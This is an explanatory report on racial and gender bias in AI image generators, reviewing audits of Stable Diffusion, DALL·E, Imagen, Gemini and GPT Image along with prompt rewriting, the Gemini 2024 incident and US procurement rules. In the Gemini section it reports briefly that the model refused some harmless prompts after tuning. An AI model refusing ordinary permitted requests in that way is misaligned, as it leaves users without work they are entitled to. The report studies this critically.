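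Their measure is the proportion of pictures that would have to change category to match the census, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between the picture shares and the census shares. It averaged 31% for Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 45% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. For the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, it was below 10% in all three generators, so typing "a person with the last name Chen" has much the same effect as naming a race.

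Other proxies had much less influence. The generators drew too few Black people for surnames that are common among Black Americans, such as Charles, and Imagen 4 Fast drew far too many white people for "a person from Baltimore". In Imagen's 15,000 pictures, the software labelled only 172 people as Black. A distinctive surname can evidently override a generator's default, which was white for Imagen, but many weaker clues can't.

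Mucher and colleagues chose jobs, places and names that are common in each racial group, so their averages don't describe everyday prompts. They also tested fast, cheap versions of the generators. Gemini's labels for who looked Hispanic often differed from the human checkers' labels, which makes the figures for that group unreliable, but the finding that Imagen's pictures show few Black people doesn't depend on that category.

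### The first tests, on Stable Diffusion

Bianchi and colleagues began with ten descriptions of people, such as "an attractive person" and "a poor person". They put each into the prompt "A photo of the face of …" and generated 100 pictures. The faces for "an attractive person" came close to what the researchers call a "White ideal", with features such as pale skin and blue eyes. "A poor person" and "a thug" gave dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" gave brown faces with dark hair and beards. "A person cleaning" gave only faces with stereotypically feminine features. For these prompts, the researchers describe what they saw and publish random samples, but they did not count how many faces fit each description.

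They did count for ten occupations, again with 100 pictures each, and compared the results with US labour statistics from 2021. By their measure, 99% of the pictured software developers were white, compared with 56% of real ones. All the housekeepers, nurses and flight attendants were women, although women are only a slight majority of real flight attendants.

The comparison of cooks and chefs is more revealing than the extreme percentages because the generator reversed a real difference instead of exaggerating it. In the labour statistics, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but most of the generated chefs were white and most of the generated cooks weren't. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and the researchers argue that the generator links whiteness with prestige.

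The team also tested household objects to see whether leaving people out altogether would help. They generated pictures of each object with no location in the prompt, then with "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa" added. The pictures with no location were closest to the North American ones for 99% of front doors, 99% of armchairs, 96% of kitchens and 100% of backyards.

All these percentages are based on labels assigned using CLIP. For people, the researchers took photographs from the Chicago Face Dataset, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender, and averaged the CLIP embeddings for each group. They then gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. They labeled the objects the same way, using an average for each continent.

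This method assigns every picture to one of the options, even when none of them fits. The only racial categories were White, Black and Asian, and the only continents were North America, Asia and Africa, so a typical French front door might well be labelled North American. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder, so the labels and the pictures may share some errors. Such errors could easily shift a result by several percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 56% and 99%, particularly as almost all the faces in the published sample of software developers are pale and masculine.

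### Four ways to ask for a person

Occupations and traits carry obvious associations, so a stricter test of neutral wording leaves those out too. Balestri ran one in early 2026 on two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He used four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable, adding only the word "photorealistic". He collected 400 pictures per prompt from each generator, 3,200 in all. Software found a face in every picture and estimated its gender, race and age.

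The software classified 96.4% of the people as white (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT). It labelled no one in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian, and in GPT's 1,600 it labelled 38 people as Black and six as Asian. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, and children and old people rarely appeared.

By default, Gemini mostly generated women (93.7%), while GPT mostly generated men (70.6%). The table gives the share of women for each prompt.

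| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

The people GPT generated were 99.2% men for the prompt "a human being" and 72.5% women for "someone", a difference far too large to be chance. Users would not expect this difference from the ordinary meaning of the two phrases. Switching generators would also reverse the more common gender for three of the four prompts.

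The skin-tone measurements make the racial result for Gemini less certain. For "a person", about 71% of Gemini's faces had skin of Fitzpatrick type III or darker, compared with about 6% of GPT's. Many of the faces that the software classified as white therefore had medium skin tones. Some of these people might look Latino or Middle Eastern to a human viewer, although the make-up Gemini adds to women may also have made their skin measure darker. GPT's figure of 96.9% fits its skin tones better. Both generators still showed almost no Black people, since only about 2% of Gemini's faces and none of GPT's had the two darkest skin types.

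Balestri tested the generators through their APIs, which developers use to build them into other software. ChatGPT or the Gemini app may rewrite a prompt before passing it on, so people who use those apps could get different results. He suggests that Google's attempts to counter male bias may have overcorrected, but an outside audit can't test that. Both companies have released newer generators since January.

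### Generators released later in 2026

GPT Image 2 still draws mostly men when a prompt about software engineering calls for one person. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) based 25 prompts on the topics of real university courses. One was a request for a picture of a software engineer debugging a project. They made ten pictures per prompt with GPT Image 2 and ten with Google's Imagen 4. Two people labelled the pictures, which avoids the errors of automatic labelling.

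Adding up the published counts gives these totals for pictures of a single person.

| | GPT Image 2 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 93% | 76% |
| Women | 7% | 16% |
| Gender unclear | 0% | 8% |
| Light skin | 84% | 95% |

For comparison, about 74% of US bachelor's students in computer science are men. All nine of GPT Image 2's women appeared in pictures about user interfaces. On every other topic, including databases, testing and programming, all 114 people it drew alone were men. These included ten for the use of AI, a topic for which Imagen's ten were all women. The totals depend heavily on which topics the courses covered, since a single prompt could contribute ten people of the same gender.

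Prompts that called for several people gave more varied results. With no identity words in the prompts, GPT Image 2's groups were 52% men and 46% women, and most groups had a mix of skin tones. Entezami and colleagues conclude that both generators usually draw diverse groups, but their counts support this much better for GPT Image 2. Imagen's groups had 507 men, 156 women and 125 people whose gender the labellers couldn't determine. More than half of the people in Imagen's groups were in groups without a mix of skin tones.

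Users can get more variety from GPT Image 2 without naming anyone's race or gender by asking for a team, but this doesn't help a lecturer who needs a picture of one programmer.

Generators also fill in attributes that few users would think to specify. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators released since 2022, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, with prompts that never mentioned looks. In the study, 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of some of the generated faces, mixed with photographs of real people, from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and the generated faces averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher for each of the 23 generators with enough rated pictures. These systems therefore tend to depict "a retail worker" as good-looking even when the prompt doesn't describe appearance.

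### Searching for prompts that hide a skew

Trying prompts by hand would miss most effects like the one with "someone". Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, automated the task. A language model writes a prompt word by word, under instructions not to mention gender or race. As it writes, small classifiers read the internal activity of the image generator and estimate whom the picture will show. To find prompts that favour men, the software looks for the text s with the highest value of

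log P(s) + λ log P(man | s).

Here P(s) is the probability the language model assigns to the text, which favours natural wording. P(man | s) is the classifiers' estimate, averaged over several runs of the generator. Raising λ gives the skew more weight in the search.

The researchers produced 100 prompts with each method, discarded those that revealed the person's gender and generated ten pictures from each of the rest. They tested the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the version that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned to show balanced groups. The table gives the share of men.

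| Source of the prompts | Original model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' test prompts | 53% | 49% |
| Language model, asked for neutral prompts | 69% | 59% |
| Language model, asked to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% |
| Automated search, high λ | 91% | 76% |

The second row matters most for ordinary users, because no one was trying to produce a skew there. The balanced model's images looked balanced on prompts like those used to train it, but were noticeably more male when a language model wrote the prompts. The racial mix also shifted, from 28% white and 23% Black on the researchers' prompts to 48% white and 13% Black on the language model's neutral prompts.

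The search was worse at finding prompts that favour women. It raised women's share to 66% in the original model but only 42% in the balanced one, below the 51% from the researchers' own prompts.

A search for extreme cases gives little evidence of how common they are. Some of the prompts it found were also not neutral. At the high setting of λ, the researchers had to discard about a fifth of the male-biased prompts because they revealed gender. One of their published examples still describes a doctor committed to "her" patient, and another describes an engineer wearing a red dress and a pearl.

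Other examples are phrases that anyone might write. Men made up 58% of the pictures for "artist" and 79% when the prompt added "focusing intently". For "scientist", adding "with intense focus" raised men's share from 65% to 95%. The added phrase multiplied the ratio of men to women by about 2.7 for artists and about 10 for scientists. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a phrase's effect depends on the words around it. If so, no list of neutral words could be reliable, because a phrase that is harmless in one prompt could be a strong proxy in another.

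Newer generators may not fix this. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of occupational prompts, found that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had less gender bias on average than earlier versions but was more sensitive to how the prompt was phrased. Its average sensitivity score was 13.3, compared with 9.6 for version 1.5.

### Neutral wording in other languages

Gender is easy to leave out in English because "doctor" covers everyone. German has "Doktor" for a man and "Doktorin" for a woman, and speakers traditionally use the masculine form when they don't know or don't want to specify the gender. French, Spanish, Italian and Arabic have similar conventions.

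Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, tested several prompt wordings intended to reduce gender bias. They wrote prompts for 150 occupations in nine languages and tested them on five generators, with 100 pictures per prompt. Besides job titles, they tried descriptions that avoid the title, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" for an accountant. They measured bias as deviation from equal shares of men and women.

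The descriptions gave substantially less biased results on average than the titles, but the remaining skew was still far larger than chance would produce. The improvement also varied widely between languages and generators, so a user couldn't count on getting it. Friedrich and colleagues call rewording largely ineffective, which understates the average improvement.

The improvement makes sense if job titles are proxies for gender. Replacing "accountant" with a description removes whatever the generator has learned about accountants and uses words with weaker links to gender. Descriptions also produced more scenes of people at work and fewer portraits. One generator, MultiFusion, typically needed 122 attempts to produce 100 visible faces, up from 109 with job titles.

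German also has the gender star, which joins both forms in one word, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer. Bias was slightly lower with the star than with either titles or descriptions. But the star tended to shift images from men to women and not the reverse, so it could make the images for a mostly female occupation more skewed. This is probably because the text encoder splits the word into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending. The star itself has little effect, so the generator receives almost the same input as for "Juristin", a female lawyer.

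However, the generators were also biased in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender, so grammar isn't the main source of the problem. They came closest to balance in languages they had barely learned, where the pictures often had little to do with the prompt. A low bias score can therefore mean that the generator couldn't interpret the prompt.

Still, grammar can have a large effect when it conflicts with a stereotype. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) took 200 nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with a stereotype, such as the French "une sentinelle", a feminine word for a guard. The nouns came from five languages, and the researchers compared prompts containing them with English translations in DALL·E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro. Masculine nouns produced 73% men, compared with 22% for their English equivalents. Feminine nouns had a much weaker effect,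 producing 38% women, compared with 28% in English. In DALL·E 3, German feminine nouns reduced the share of women from 53% to 25%.

These words are unusual by design, so the effect on everyday job titles is probably smaller. Some of them also name things rather than people. The German "der Tratsch", for instance, means idle talk, and it is unclear what a generator should draw when a prompt asks for a human representing it.

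Switching the prompt's language can also reduce one kind of bias while increasing another. *BAFIS* (2026) compared English and German prompts about occupations. The German prompts produced more ethnic bias, but less gender bias in every category of work except service and hospitality.

### What leaving identity out does prevent

Term avoidance prevents stereotypes that depend on naming a group. When Bianchi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for "an Ethiopian man", the images often showed someone who looked malnourished, and images of "an Iraqi man" sometimes included war and soldiers. The car in "a photo of an American man with his car" was shiny and new, while the cars shown with Ethiopian and Iraqi men were in poor condition. A user who types "a man with his car" gives the generator no nationality to associate with these details.

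Much newer systems show a similar effect for attractiveness. Alvero and colleagues also named 14 racial, ethnic and national groups in their prompts, and scored the faces with three automatic measures, each trained on ratings from different people. Nigerian, Black and Ethiopian faces scored lowest on all three. The measures could favour white faces, so the team also applied them to photographs of real people. On the main measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures, so the generators had made it considerably larger.

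Leaving race and gender out of the prompt only partly avoids stereotypes. It stops the generator from adding details based on a named group, such as a broken car for an Ethiopian man, but the generator can still pick a group based on the details in the prompt. This is why "a poor person" produced dark-skinned faces without any mention of race.

In the generators that Balestri tested, leaving race and gender out of the prompt also works partly by keeping some groups out of the pictures. A prompt for "a person" is unlikely to produce a demeaning picture of an Ethiopian man if it hardly ever produces a Black man. Someone who wants a respectful picture of an Ethiopian man has to specify "Ethiopian" in the prompt, and so has to rely on whatever the generator has learned about Ethiopians.

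## Does naming race and gender work better than avoiding them?

Naming an identity gives a user much more control over who appears in a picture than leaving it out. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion drew the named gender 98% of the time. But other words in the prompt can override the identity word. Users can add identity words themselves, or the system can add them by rewriting the prompt.

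### Asking for the opposite of a stereotype

Bianchi and colleagues tried to correct Stable Diffusion's stereotypes by contradicting them in the prompt. "A poor person" had produced dark-skinned faces, so they asked for "a white poor person". Most of the faces still had darker skin, and the word "white" mainly added features such as blue eyes. "A white terrorist" often produced men with long beards that matched the Middle Eastern stereotype.

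Prompts that specified wealth were no more successful. "A photo of an African man and his fancy house" produced a simple or broken-down building, and so did a version with "mansion". "A wealthy African man and his house" put the man in a suit but left the house the same. Suitable photographs do exist on the web, where a Google Images search for "African man and his mansion" found a man in opulent African-style clothing in front of an ornate house.

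A human illustrator would take "white" as deciding the person's race. In the generator, it is only one influence on the image, and whatever the training pictures associate with "poor" can outweigh it. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the model is fundamentally unable to separate poverty from Blackness, whatever the prompt. That is a strong claim to base on a few prompts and one early generator, especially as they published examples rather than counts. The examples do show that naming a race can fail when it conflicts with a stereotype.

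Sometimes an image generator shows the identity named in the prompt but changes the person's role. Researchers asked DALL·E for "a disabled woman leading a meeting". The picture included a visibly disabled woman, but she was listening to someone else. When they replaced "disabled" with "blonde", the woman led the meeting. An audit that only counted disabled people would have recorded the first picture as a success.

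### Asking for diversity

A user can also ask for variety instead of naming a particular group. Bianchi and colleagues tried adding "from diverse cultures" to Stable Diffusion prompts, citing a 2022 report by Bansal and colleagues that such phrases could make a generator's pictures more varied. The phrase helped with some prompts, such as those for software developers and flight attendants. But 100 pictures each of "exotic" people and "terrorists" from diverse cultures still showed the same stereotypes. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the generator associates "diverse" with being different from a white American default.

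Another, more basic difficulty is that a generator usually makes each picture separately. A single portrait of a CEO can't be diverse, so the generator may instead draw a CEO from an under-represented group every time.

In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) describe a small experiment with five image generators. They asked for a CEO, a nurse, a software engineer, a teacher and an athlete, with ten pictures per prompt, then repeated the requests with explicit instructions to show diversity. At least two people labelled each picture.

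The table averages their published results over the five occupations. Gender skew is the distance between women's share and 50%, calculated for each occupation and then averaged. Each cell lists the figure for the neutral prompts first and the figure for the diversity prompts second.

| Generator | Women | Gender skew (points) | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% → 72% | 22 → 30 | 4% → 16% |
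| Imagen 4 | 58% → 84% | 32 → 38 | 66% → 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% → 60% | 31 → 30 | 76% → 42% |
| SDXL Turbo | 40% → 78% | 50 → 36 | 66% → 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% → 82% | 50 → 48 | 68% → 8% |
| Average | 52% → 75% | 37 → 37 | 56% → 15% |

The instructions changed who appeared in the images but not the average gender skew. Grok-2's CEOs and software engineers went from all men to all women, while its nurses and teachers were all women with and without the instructions. Only SDXL Turbo became clearly more balanced by gender, but it no longer generated any white people, and all its software engineers were Black.

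With ten pictures per prompt, any single result could be off by a wide margin. The racial figures count only people labelled Asian, Black or White, so they may miss some of the added variety. DALL·E 3 was unusual in showing hardly any white people for "neutral" prompts, perhaps because OpenAI's software had already added identity terms to them. But in several generators one uniform set of pictures replaced another, and this pattern is too extreme to be chance.

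### Do people prefer the corrected pictures?

A language model can write more specific instructions than "show diversity". Barve and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 100 short prompts to avoid stereotypes while keeping their meaning. The rewrite of "a Bangladeshi person" described a confident, smartly dressed person in a city. They ran both sets of prompts through DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core, and scored the images on their Social Stereotype Index, which is the proportion of checklist questions for which GPT-4o reports a stereotype.

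| Type of prompt | Original | Rewritten | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupations | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjectives, such as "rude" | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and graded the pictures, which may make the results look better than they are. Two of the researchers checked its answers for 90 sets of pictures and agreed with about 88% of the answers, so large errors are unlikely.

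The larger problem is that only two of the index's nine questions about occupations concern gender and race. The others cover things like clothing, props and background, so a picture's score can fall a lot even if it still shows the same kind of person. When Barve and colleagues looked at the pictures, they found that this had often happened. The prompt "A musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now playing to an audience instead of alone. The dietitians were still all women. "A CEO" changed more, from a lone white man to a mixed group around a table, though a user who wanted a portrait might not consider that an improvement.

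The team also asked 17 people in the United States to choose between the two versions for nine prompts each. They showed no clear preference, choosing the rewritten version in 72 of the 153 comparisons (47%) and the original in 66 (43%), and were undecided in the rest. In interviews, participants said they valued diversity, but they often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had imagined. Some of the rewritten prompts had also drifted from the request. For "a felon", the index score fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the pictures no longer clearly showed a felon.

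### How OpenAI began adding identities

Most users won't write a careful prompt for every picture, so developers have tried to do it for them. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to DALL·E 2 intended to make its pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The change applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI described the technique only as working "at the system level", meaning that it acted around the generator instead of retraining it.

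OpenAI said that users in an internal evaluation were "12x more likely" to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The figure measures people's impressions, and OpenAI published neither of the two rates behind it, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure also doesn't measure balance, because users might say that a set with nine white firefighters and one Black firefighter included diverse people.

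Outside evidence suggests that OpenAI's change, which adds identities to prompts that lack them, worked on the prompts it targeted. Bianchi and colleagues found a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features in DALL·E's pictures of occupations. But the change does nothing for prompts that already name an identity. "An African man standing next to a house" still produced a more worn-down house than the same prompt for an American man. When the researchers asked for both men next to one house, the house was in good condition.

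### How DALL·E 3 rewrites a prompt

OpenAI explained the method more fully for DALL·E 3, which it built into ChatGPT in 2023. When a user asks for "a portrait of a veterinarian", ChatGPT follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, and writes a longer description, which DALL·E 3 draws from in place of the user's words. ChatGPT removes the names of public figures and describes branded objects in generic terms. If the request leaves open who the people are, it should also add attributes such as a gender and an ethnicity. OpenAI calls this "grounding" the prompt.

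Early testers' pictures were skewed, so OpenAI tuned the system prompt to ask for more varied people. It also tried having a second language model rewrite ChatGPT's description before it reached DALL·E 3. The table gives the scores for each combination.

| System prompt | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
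| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0. Tuning the system prompt had added 3.2 points, while a second rewrite added between 10 and 13, so the company left out most of the available improvement. It cited latency, performance and user experience. A second rewrite requires running another model before image generation can start, which delays every image, including those without people.

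The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's ideal behaviour, and the company warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 64 doesn't mean that 64% of the pictures were unbiased. OpenAI's demographic tests checked whether the system added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of who appeared in the pictures.

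### Why coverage matters

In principle, rewriting prompts can produce any mix the developer wants. The software picks an identity at random for each picture and names it in the prompt. AlDahoul and colleagues' race-balanced variant of SDXL works this way. This method has an advantage over asking for "diversity" in every prompt, because the variety comes from the random choice and the generator only has to follow the prompt.

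The result depends on how many prompts the system rewrites. Suppose a generator shows women in a share w of its pictures for "a surgeon". The system names a gender in a fraction r of the requests, choosing women half the time, and the generator always draws the gender it is given. Women's share of the pictures is then

w′ = 0.5r + w(1 − r).

If w is 5%, rewriting every prompt gives 50% women. Rewriting half of them gives 27.5%, and rewriting a fifth gives 14%.

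Coverage may fail on long prompts. In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) had ChatGPT write 80 short stories about pastors, judges, poets and rappers without any demographic details, then asked it to illustrate them with DALL·E 3. The main character was a man in 76 of the 80 pictures and white in 72. Every pastor and every judge was a white man. Women appeared in the background of 60 pictures, often as onlookers.

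Ferreira concluded that the extra detail seemed to have bypassed OpenAI's measures for varying the people. In the one rewritten prompt he published, ChatGPT had shortened a story about a poet without adding a race or gender. The system may treat a long prompt as complete even if it never describes the person. However, Ferreira submitted the stories in batches of ten, and he noticed that repeating a task within one conversation made this kind of failure worse. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of repetition. He also labelled all the pictures himself.

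Rewriting prompts too much causes different errors. According to OpenAI, early versions of the DALL·E 3 system sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to nonhuman things. Attributes could also spread from one person to another. When a prompt for a concert scene described the guitarist as Asian and left the violinist's ethnicity open, DALL·E 3 tended to draw the violinist as Asian too. This didn't happen when the prompt described the guitarist as African.

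An image generator can get a group wrong even when the prompt specifies its size, gender and racial makeup. Ferreira asked DALL·E 3 for ten pastors, seven men and three women, with a stated racial mix. It drew 21 adults, and he counted 16 men and three women among them. This is one picture from a 2024 system, but it suggests that naming identities was much less reliable for a group than for one person.

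### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of diversification was in Google's Gemini app. In February 2024, Google switched off the app's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after adding it. Users had posted historically inaccurate pictures of people of colour, and critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*.

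Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the decision the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had wanted the feature to suit users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning meant to produce this variety didn't account for requests where variety would clearly be wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

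A simple rule can easily lead to the first mistake. Neither "a firefighter" nor "a US founding father" mentions race, so a system that adds racial variety whenever a prompt leaves race out will treat them alike. It would need knowledge of history to tell them apart. The Decoder reported that Meta's image generator, Imagine, made the same mistake in a test by the news site Axios, where it showed founding fathers and popes as people of colour.

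The refusals matter just as much for anyone who relies on naming identities, because a system that refuses such prompts leaves users with its defaults. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and that Google had never wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group.

Raghavan didn't say how Google tuned the feature. Google may have rewritten prompts, trained the model differently, or both, so the case is better evidence about diversification in general than about rewriting prompts.

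### Testing for the opposite error

OpenAI now tests for this kind of mistake with prompts whose subjects should all look alike in some respect, such as "the founding fathers" or "a stereotypical Indian person". In the results OpenAI published in its 2025 addendum, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures had the expected attributes 92% of the time, compared with 97% for 4o image generation, the generator OpenAI released in March 2025. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, and it considers the test saturated, meaning so easy that it no longer separates better models from worse ones.

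A high score on this test alone is poor evidence of good judgement, because a generator that drew white men for every prompt would get the founding fathers right each time. The result is informative because the same addendum reports that 4o image generation's pictures were more varied than DALL·E 3's when the prompt was under-specified. It improved on both tests, so variety and historical accuracy don't have to trade off, at least at this level. They did trade off in Gemini, whose tuning didn't distinguish between under-specified and historical prompts.

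The test does not cover requests for unhistorical images. If a user asks for a Black George Washington, OpenAI expects the model to draw one.

### Is it right for a system to add identities?

Someone who types "a doctor" and gets a South Asian woman may feel that the system has overridden the request. OpenAI concedes that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and conflict with what the user wants. The usual reply is that the user didn't ask for a white man either, and that if the system adds nothing, its training data determines who appears. This is convincing when the prompt leaves race and gender open, but it doesn't justify changing a person whom the user has described or whom the context identifies.

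Accuracy is harder, because for most prompts nobody can say what the accurate mix would be. Ferreira argues that a generic scene such as a technology conference has no correct demographic profile until someone specifies the place and time, since a conference in Nairobi won't look like one in Silicon Valley. Yet he objects to assigning identities at random with equal odds. When he had ChatGPT-4o add a gender and ethnicity to written descriptions of 20 pastors, it made half of them women and only five white, although most American pastors are white men. In his view, assigning identities this way abandons the goal of representing the world. Developers could instead base the odds on context. OpenAI says it eventually wants pictures for under-specified prompts to suit each user's location. That would make some pictures more realistic, but it would also build local inequalities into the defaults,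 so users in a country with few female engineers would see few women in pictures of engineers.

The experiments best support the criticism of tokenism, the inclusion of a few people from a group for the sake of appearances. The women in Ferreira's images were mostly in the background, and the disabled woman in Bianchi and colleagues' study was shown listening while someone else led. Adding identity words changes faces more easily than roles. Faces still have some effect on their own, since people in AlDahoul and colleagues' surveys who saw a varied set of faces gave less stereotyped estimates than people who saw none. But those faces were the subject of each picture, and nobody has shown that a woman at the back of a courtroom has the same effect.

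Efforts to avoid stereotypes can also remove cultural details. Barve and colleagues found that their rewritten prompts replaced regional settings and clothing with generic offices and cityscapes. They point out that a sushi chef in traditional dress may be authentic rather than offensive.

The secrecy of prompt rewriting is the easiest problem to fix. A user who can't see the added words can't remove them, and may assume the image shows how the generator depicts a doctor without them. Displaying the rewritten prompt and letting the user edit it would make mistakes like Gemini's easier to understand and correct, and the developer could still keep varied defaults. This would help less with variety that comes from training, because there are no added words to show.

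### The US order on "woke AI"

In the United States, the dispute has reached government purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI, and includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" in DEI. Its main example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. The order names no company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects it with the 2024 problems at Google and Meta.

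The order applies only to what federal agencies buy. Any large language model (LLM) they buy must meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

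The order defines an LLM as a model that produces natural-language responses, and it lets agencies decide how to treat other AI models, with guidance from the White House budget office. A stand-alone image generator therefore isn't automatically covered, but a chat assistant that rewrites prompts for one probably is. The order clearly allows a user to ask for a female doctor. A hidden instruction to vary doctors' gender is more likely to violate it than a disclosed one. The order doesn't define a neutral mix of doctors, so it can't be used to decide whether a mostly male default is any less biased than a balanced one.

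The order was still in force in late October 2026, but agencies were applying it differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the GSA had dropped the ban on embedding ideological judgments after complaints about its drafts. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The clause covers chatbots and other products in which an LLM is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking will follow.

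The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. In a memo of 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them contract templates built around the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Its departments can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same assistant to the Pentagon and to a civilian agency may therefore have to satisfy two different descriptions of neutrality.

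## How much bias remains in systems that have these safeguards?

Bianchi and colleagues (2023) gave DALL·E, which already had OpenAI's safeguards, some of the prompts that had produced stereotypes in Stable Diffusion. Prompts for occupations now produced varied people, but other stereotypes remained, including the African man's worn-down house and the disabled woman who didn't lead the meeting. "A happy couple" and "a happy family" still produced what looked like a man and a woman. Household objects looked North American by default, and adding "in Africa" to the prompt added signs of poverty. These examples don't show how often the stereotypes appear, but they all came from the first page of results, so the team didn't have to search for them.

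Bianchi and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had addressed occupational bias because computer scientists had studied it more than most other kinds. If they are right, developers fix the biases that researchers measure, and a good result on a familiar test is weak evidence about other biases.

A technical explanation could also account for some of these cases, because OpenAI's change didn't apply to prompts that already named an identity, such as "an African man". But "a happy family" doesn't specify the parents' genders, just as "a firefighter" doesn't specify the person's gender, so OpenAI could have varied the couples in much the same way. The researchers' explanation therefore fits this case better.

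### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on 4o image generation gives unusually detailed results for a commercial system. It compares the generator with DALL·E 3 on under-specified prompts about individuals (e.g. "a happy person") and groups (e.g. "three construction workers").

| Share of people shown | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
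| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
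| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI also reports the entropy and the percentage of prompts with heterogeneous outputs over 20 runs.

| | Entropy, DALL·E 3 | Entropy, 4o | Heterogeneous, DALL·E 3 | Heterogeneous, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, individuals | 0.17 | 0.27 | 35% | 46% |
| Gender, groups | 0.82 | 0.95 | 95% | 100% |
| Race, individuals | 0.13 | 0.36 | 52% | 85% |
| Race, groups | 0.27 | 0.50 | 80% | 100% |
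| Skin tone, individuals | 0.18 | 0.50 | 61% | 96% |
| Skin tone, groups | 0.26 | 0.61 | 89% | 100% |

OpenAI concludes that the new generator shows less bias on all its metrics. Entropy and heterogeneity did rise in every row, but some groups became rarer. The combined share of the three Asian categories fell from 7% to 4% among individuals and from 13% to 7% among people in groups. Entropy still rose because Black people replaced part of a very large white majority. Southeast Asian people and people with very dark skin each made up 0% of the people drawn by either generator, to the nearest percentage point.

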